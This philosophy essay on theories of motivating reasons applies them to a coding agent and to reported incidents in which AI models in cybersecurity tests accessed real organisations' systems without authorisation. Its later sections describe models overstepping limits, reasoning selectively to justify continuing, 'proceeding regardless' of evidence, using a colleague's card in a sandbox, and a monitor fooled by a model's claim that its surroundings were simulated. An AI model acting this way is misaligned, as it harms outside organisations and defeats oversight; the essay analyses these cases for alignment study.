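Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects reason explanations for the decisions of black-box models. He divides accounts of such explanations into two families. On causal or dispositional accounts, reasons depend on states that cause or dispose an agent to act, but it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to treating anything as counting in favour of a decision. On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must assume that the decision-maker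 has concerns and beliefs we can recognise, and must be able to answer further questions about why it thought the decision a good one. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He recommends causal explanations instead, because talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much from a system and rely on it too heavily.

*Justifiability and AI* takes a position between these views, agreeing that a good explanation should supply motivating reasons but criticising after-the-fact approximations because they do not let users see what happens inside the model. This criticism is fair in Herbert's case, because if the simpler model matches the software's rankings but reaches them in a different way, he could end up arguing against reasons the software never had. Zerilli's standard of tracking behaviour would help only if the match also held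 for new applicants, including ones unlike those used to test it.

### Agents that write down their premises

Graff's argument concerns black-box models and the methods for explaining them. The coding agent is different because it writes its premise before acting and can answer further questions. If someone asks why it wants datefold, it can write that the user needs dates from a spreadsheet. If they then ask why it doesn't read the dates without a library, it can write that this would take longer and cause more errors. These answers refer to concerns that anyone would recognise, so the agent seems to meet part of Graff's condition for an interpretative explanation.

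But the answers must also be accurate. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the explanations models give of their own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect how the model produced it. This is a strong objection to relying on an explanation the agent gives afterwards, but it is weaker when the agent wrote the premise before the command, because researchers can edit the premise and see whether the command changes.

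Suppose they do, and find that the command depends on the premise. Graff could reply that this shows only causation. A spelling mistake in the user's request might also change the command, and nobody would say that the agent treated the mistake as a reason. To answer him, we would need to find that the agent responds to the premise as someone responds to a reason. It should drop the plan if it learns that datefold reads only text files, but not if it learns that datefold has a new logo. It should prefer a better library if it finds one. If it discovers that it made up the name, it should treat this as a mistake and be more careful with the next name.

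If an agent did all of this reliably, Graff's objection would be much weaker. He could still insist that treating something as a reason requires consciousness, or a commitment that lasts longer than one session. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues against the idea that human decisions are just as opaque as those of AI systems, and commitment may be one relevant difference between the two. A person who gives a reason for a decision often tries to act consistently with it later. An agent's written premise can have a similar effect while it remains in the context, but a new session will start without it unless the software saves it.

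Graff's argument applies more clearly to an agent that issues the command without writing any premise. Researchers would have no sentence to edit, and Sarkar's objection would apply to any explanation the agent gave afterwards. They would have to look for a state inside the network that represented what datefold does, then change it to see whether the agent still installed the library.

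## What depends on which view is right

Suppose again that the coding agent has whatever beliefs, desires and knowledge each view requires. Its reason for running the install command would then be as follows, where "the fact" and "the proposition" are both that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets.

| View | True case | False case | Lucky case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologism | Its belief, with its desire for the dates | Its belief, with its desire for the dates | Its belief, with its desire for the dates |
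| Factualism (Alvarez) | The fact | An apparent reason only | The fact |
| Factualism with Hyman's knowledge requirement | The fact | An apparent reason only | Neither a reason nor an apparent reason |
| Propositionalism | The proposition | The proposition | The proposition |
| Disjunctive view (Hornsby) | The fact (F-type) | What it believes (B-type) | What it believes (B-type) |
| Mixed view (Beldan) | The fact | Its believing the proposition | Unclear |

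The entries differ a good deal, but the philosophers behind them would agree on almost everything that happened. In the false case, they all accept that the library did not exist, that the agent believed it did, and that this belief led to the command. They may therefore disagree only about what to call a reason.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, tests this suspicion with a method from the philosopher David Chalmers. On Chalmers's account, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. The test is to stop using the expression and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal.

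In Cunningham's example, Ted says that marriage is between a man and a woman, while Matt says that two people of the same sex can marry. But they agree about how the law should treat same-sex couples, the moral standing of these relationships and how social attitudes should change, so they would have nothing left to argue about if they stopped using the word "marriage".

Suppose that nobody may say "the reason" or "the agent's reason". Supporters and opponents of psychologism both distinguish the mental states that cause an action from the consideration that the agent treats as favouring it. They could instead call the states "primary reasons" and the consideration a "deliberative reason". Cunningham looks for a remaining disagreement about the agent's mental states or about explanation. Both sides accept that the agent has the belief and that it helps to cause the action, so they don't disagree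 about the agent's mental states. They would disagree about explanation if opponents of psychologism thought that the fact itself always explains the action. But propositionalists, who also oppose psychologism, think that an agent can have a reason when there is no such fact.

Factualists and propositionalists also disagree only about which of two conditions to call "acting for a reason". Both accept that an agent can act in the light of a fact only if there is such a fact, and that a mistaken agent acts on something that seems to it to favour the action.

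This is convincing for the false case, but less so for the lucky case. In the false case, if we take away the word "reason", the main thing left is Dancy's old claim that a falsehood can explain an action, which few philosophers accept. In the lucky case, we can still state Hyman and Locke's disagreement about whether a fact can guide someone who does not know it. We can also still ask whether knowledge explains actions in a way that mere belief cannot. But both questions are about how facts guide people, and we could settle them without deciding whether reasons are mental states.

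### The price of a substantive dispute

Cunningham thinks it would be uncharitable to accuse so many philosophers of arguing about a word for decades, and so looks for a bolder claim behind their arguments. Many of them use error cases to argue that a mistaken person can act rationally and so must act for a reason. Alvarez replies that an apparent reason is enough for someone to act rationally.

Cunningham argues that to block that reply, they have to hold that acting rationally means responding to something that makes it the case that one rationally ought to act. Supporters of psychologism then have to base this "ought" on the agent's own mental states, most naturally through a requirement of coherence. For example, someone who intends to read the dates and believes that this requires a library is rationally required to intend to get one. Propositionalists have to base the "ought" on what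 the agent believes, so that an agent ought, in a special subjective sense, to do what it would have reason to do if its beliefs were true. Either way, an agent can meet its obligations whatever the outside world is like. Cunningham calls this the Anaemic View, after Davidson's remark that every explanation by reasons justifies an action in a "somewhat anaemic" sense.

Cunningham rejects both versions because they misdescribe what it is like to act rationally. To respond to an obligation, a person has to be aware of what creates it and treat that as creating an obligation. For example, Cassidy intends to meet an acquaintance for dinner because she promised to. She has her promise in mind, not the incoherence of believing she promised while planning to stay at home. If a man visited a sick relative partly because they were related and partly to keep his attitudes coherent, we would think something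 was wrong with his motives. Cunningham concludes that psychologism and propositionalism are either merely verbal or committed to a false claim about rationality.

The conclusion applies only to people who argue from error cases in this way. Davidson argued mainly that a reason has to cause the action, and Smith argued mainly that a reason has to be able to move the agent, and neither argument depends on a claim about what rationality requires.

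Even those who do argue from error cases could reject the requirement of awareness. Speakers of a language follow rules of grammar that they have never thought about, and Cassidy might keep her plans coherent in the same way. Cunningham answers that rational people can take control of what they do by conscious reasoning, which must start from some consideration. But Cassidy could reason from her promise even if coherence was what made her reasoning good. She would then be wrong about what makes her intention rational. That is an objection, though a fairly weak one, since people are often wrong about what makes their thinking good.

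Cunningham prefers a disjunctive account of rationality, on which a person who has the facts right responds to a real normative reason. A mistaken person acts rationally if her action fits what seems to her to be such a reason, and the fit is not accidental. Unlike the table's entries, this is a claim about what makes actions rational, so it still stands when the word "reason" is banned.

### Pluralism

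Another response is to stop assuming that all reasons are the same kind of thing. Glock and Schmidt (2021), in *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations*, reject psychologism but accept several kinds of reason outside the mind, including states of affairs (whether or not they obtain), goals and rules.

A woman who runs to a bus stop can give "catching the bus" as her reason. This goal is not a fact, since running would be pointless if she had already caught the bus. It is also different from the fact that she has the goal. Alvarez objects that a dog digging for a bone has a goal too, and that it is much more controversial to say that the dog acts for a reason. Glock and Schmidt accept that it does. They add that people readily answer "What is her reason?" by naming a goal.

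In Glock and Schmidt's example, Julie puts her shoes in a cabinet because that is the rule at her daycare centre. She would rather drop them where she stands, and when she thinks about what to do, she thinks about the rule, not about a further goal of obeying rules. They also cite experiments in which three-year-olds predicted other people's behaviour better from rules than from mental states. The experiments are evidence about how children understand other people's actions, but weaker evidence about what motivates those people.

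In the false case, a pluralist can say that the agent acted for at least one genuine reason, its goal of getting the dates, which makes the factualist's verdict less startling. But that goal would favour any library that did the job, so it does not explain why the agent chose datefold. Explaining that requires the premise about datefold, and here Glock and Schmidt have to take a side. They discuss a hotel guest who sees smoke, wrongly thinks there is a fire, and so jumps from a window. They start from the view that her reason is that there is a fire, much as propositionalists would say. So pluralism gives the agent more reasons but does not settle whether the false premise can be one of them.

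*Are Reasons Like Shampoo* goes further and denies that there is a single concept of a reason for action. On this view, debates about what reasons are will never end, which fits Cunningham's diagnosis well. But the view leaves open which of the roles philosophers give to reasons matter for a particular purpose.

### Naïve action theory

Wiland's *Psychologism and Anti-psychologism about Motivating Reasons* reviews the arguments on both sides and favours naïve action theory, which Michael Thompson developed. It explains an action by the larger action it is part of. For example, a woman clambers up a rock face because she is climbing the Matterhorn. This explanation cites something else she is doing, rather than a belief of hers or a fact about the rock, and it can be true even if she never reaches the summit.

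Wiland thinks this theory keeps the best features of psychologism and its rivals. Climbing a mountain, for example, happens in the world, as non-psychologists would like, but it is also something the climber means to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a similar hope for the theory of practical reasoning. Gottlob Frege, on one reading, derived logic from the relations between propositions rather than from the workings of the mind, and a philosopher of action could likewise study how actions are put together.

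In all three versions of the datefold example, the agent is running the install command because it is getting the dates from a spreadsheet. This can hold even in the false case, because a task can be under way even if the agent never completes it. But installing datefold is a step towards getting the dates only if datefold can read them. In the false case, the agent takes the command to be such a step when it isn't, and we have to mention the agent's false premise to explain this mistake. Naïve action theory is therefore least helpful in error cases, where the philosophers in the table disagree most.

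### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

If the views differ mainly in words, choosing between them should make little difference to how people deal with a real mistake. Some incidents from 2026 can test this. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its account of the first three.

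The same outside partner had built all of the tests. In each one, the model was given a challenge with a fictional target and told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant it could reach the internet. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to act on real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

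The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To see whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic's researchers took each result the model's tools had returned and showed it, in isolation from the rest of the record, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these results probably came from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet at only three points, about 1 per cent of its actions. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and Anthropic called the model's assessment "not only biased but also negligent".

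An unreleased research model ran such tests at length and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It took 31 per cent of the evidence from this period as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, took 66 per cent that way. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when the researchers replayed the test from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

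Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned this assumption. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it less closely. That model also took outside systems to be part of the exercise, though it had first tried to abandon the task.

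### Explaining what the models did

To apply any view from the table, one has to know which premise led the model to act. For Opus 4.7, the researchers investigated this by editing the record and replaying it. With the record unchanged, the model acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was limited to reading. A firm prohibition in the instructions cut the figure to zero. The premise that mattered was apparently that the model had permission.

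Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. The researchers added signs at one point in its record that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at roughly 45 per cent. In one replay it wrote that the evidence looked real and that it was "proceeding regardless". It always abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated one.

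An agent that acted on the premise that everything was simulated should have hesitated once it had serious doubts. The results fit better with a weaker premise, such as that the systems might still be simulated. If "might" means only that the evidence had not fully ruled this out, the premise could have been true. A factualist would then have to say that Mythos 5 acted on a fact, though the fact fell far short of favouring what it did.

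Some of the behaviour may not have depended on any premise. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays. If the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues mainly because it has already started. Momentum would be an explanatory reason for what the model did, like Angie's forgetting about the party, but it is hard to see how the model could have taken it as a consideration in favour of continuing.

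Once these facts are established, supporters of the three views would label Opus 4.7's reason differently, but none of them would have grounds to ask Anthropic for a different experiment. A supporter of psychologism would say that the reason was Opus 4.7's believing that it had permission, together with its desire to complete the task. A propositionalist would say that the reason was that it had permission, and a factualist would call this an apparent reason.

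Good evidence about a model's internal states would matter just as much to non-psychologists as to psychologists, because a consideration can't move a model that does not represent it in some way. Anthropic found some signs of unwritten doubt in Mythos 5, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. At 19 per cent of the 234 points where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can make things up, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

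Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about other questions in the case, namely what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning. The answers could change the explanation under every view in the table.

### False premises and careless ones

The incidents involved two separate faults, a false premise and an agent's carelessness in accepting it or failing to check it. Both need correcting whichever view is right, although one might expect psychologism to direct attention to the model and non-psychologism to direct it to the world.

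Anthropic later built simulated versions of the tests, which separate the two faults. In 82 per cent of 150 runs of one scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one action that would have been severely harmful if the situation had been real. Each time, it had already written that the systems, or at least the people it met, were not real. This time it was right, and it harmed nobody. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did the same in about a third of runs, again only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was still concerned, since a model that may not be able to tell a simulation from the real world cannot safely rely on such a conclusion. Similarly, in training, Mythos 5 once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in a sandbox, and the website was in fact a mock-up.

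If a model reaches a true conclusion by biased reasoning, it is in much the same position as the agent in the lucky case. But a true premise can also rest on good evidence. Anthropic says that if a simulation contains evidence that it is one, such as supposedly human messages that read like a language model's, the model's inference that it is in a simulation is justified and less worrying. A model can also accept a false premise without being careless, as when a coding agent reads documentation for a feature that the developers have advertised but not yet written.

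Even a well-founded premise may not support the action. Being in a simulation does not obviously make it acceptable to use somebody else's card, especially for a model whose habits will carry over to real websites. Singh's hiker, who fights a mountain lion because mountain lions are dangerous, makes a similar mistake.

The remedies differ accordingly. To prevent the false premise, a developer can disconnect the test properly, check that the instructions about it are correct, and state which systems are in scope. These steps would probably have prevented these four incidents, but not every incident like them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

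To reduce carelessness, the developer has to change how the model handles evidence and obstacles. Anthropic trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only if they accept failure instead of trying to get round the obstacle. It compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that received more training of this general kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score for biased reasoning was about 4.1 for the final model and 2.8 for the other. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave some of this training out of Mythos 5.

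The views classify these cases differently. Hornsby, and factualists who accept Hyman's requirement, would say that a model acts in the light of the fact that it is in a simulation only if it knows that it is. Their description of its reason therefore reflects whether the premise was well founded. A propositionalist or a supporter of psychologism would give careful and careless models the same kind of reason, and would criticise the careless model's belief separately. On either approach, developers would still have to check whether the premise was true and how the model came to accept it.

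They should also be wary of a model's statement of its premise. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. The monitor had treated a consideration the model offered for its actions as if it showed they were harmless.

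### Judging the actions

Factualists such as Alvarez and propositionalists such as Comesaña and McGrath would both criticise Mythos 5 as irrational because, even if it believed it was in a simulation, it did not form that belief rationally. But someone who accepted one of the bolder claims Cunningham identifies, that rationality is only a matter of coherence, might have to excuse the model, since its actions fitted its stated belief and its goal. This would matter in practice, because a reviewer who checked only for coherence would miss the model's selective reading of the evidence. Psychologism alone does not commit anyone to such a narrow standard.

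For some purposes, we can judge an AI system's decision without knowing what moved the system, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI*. Explaining the decision may require motivating reasons, but in their view justifying it requires only normative ones. They set aside how motivating reasons relate to mental states, so supporters of every view in the table can accept their argument.

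In one of their examples, an algorithm places a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A simplified model built afterwards might reproduce his position, but it would not show why the algorithm placed him there or why he should have to wait. Tom is owed an explanation of why the order is fair, based on considerations such as medical need and the likely benefit of a transplant. Knowing how a system works might even reduce his trust in it. If a simple and otherwise fair algorithm lowered the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car, he could understand it perfectly and still have good reason to object.

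Babic et al. compare this with a court of appeal, which reviews the reasons in a judge's written decision and does not investigate what actually moved the judge. They also describe John, who gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for an infectious disease. His motive makes sense of what he does, but he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. His choice is wrong mostly because of its likely effects on other people.

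This is a good account of how to judge a decision. Without knowing what moved Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, we can see that they should have left other organisations' systems alone. The account is less complete for judging the system that made the decision. Babic and his co-authors allow that an appeal court would want to know if the judge had taken a bribe, presumably in part because a corrupt judge can't be trusted with the next case, even if this decision was correct.

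They also say that a justification can concern the process behind a decision as well as its results. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the results were harmless but the process was poor. To improve it, Anthropic had to know what motivated each model. Evidence that the target was real did not stop Opus 4.7, which already knew this, but a notice refusing permission usually did. A reviewer who recorded only that both models had acted without justification would miss that one should have read its evidence more fairly and the other should have asked who had given it permission.
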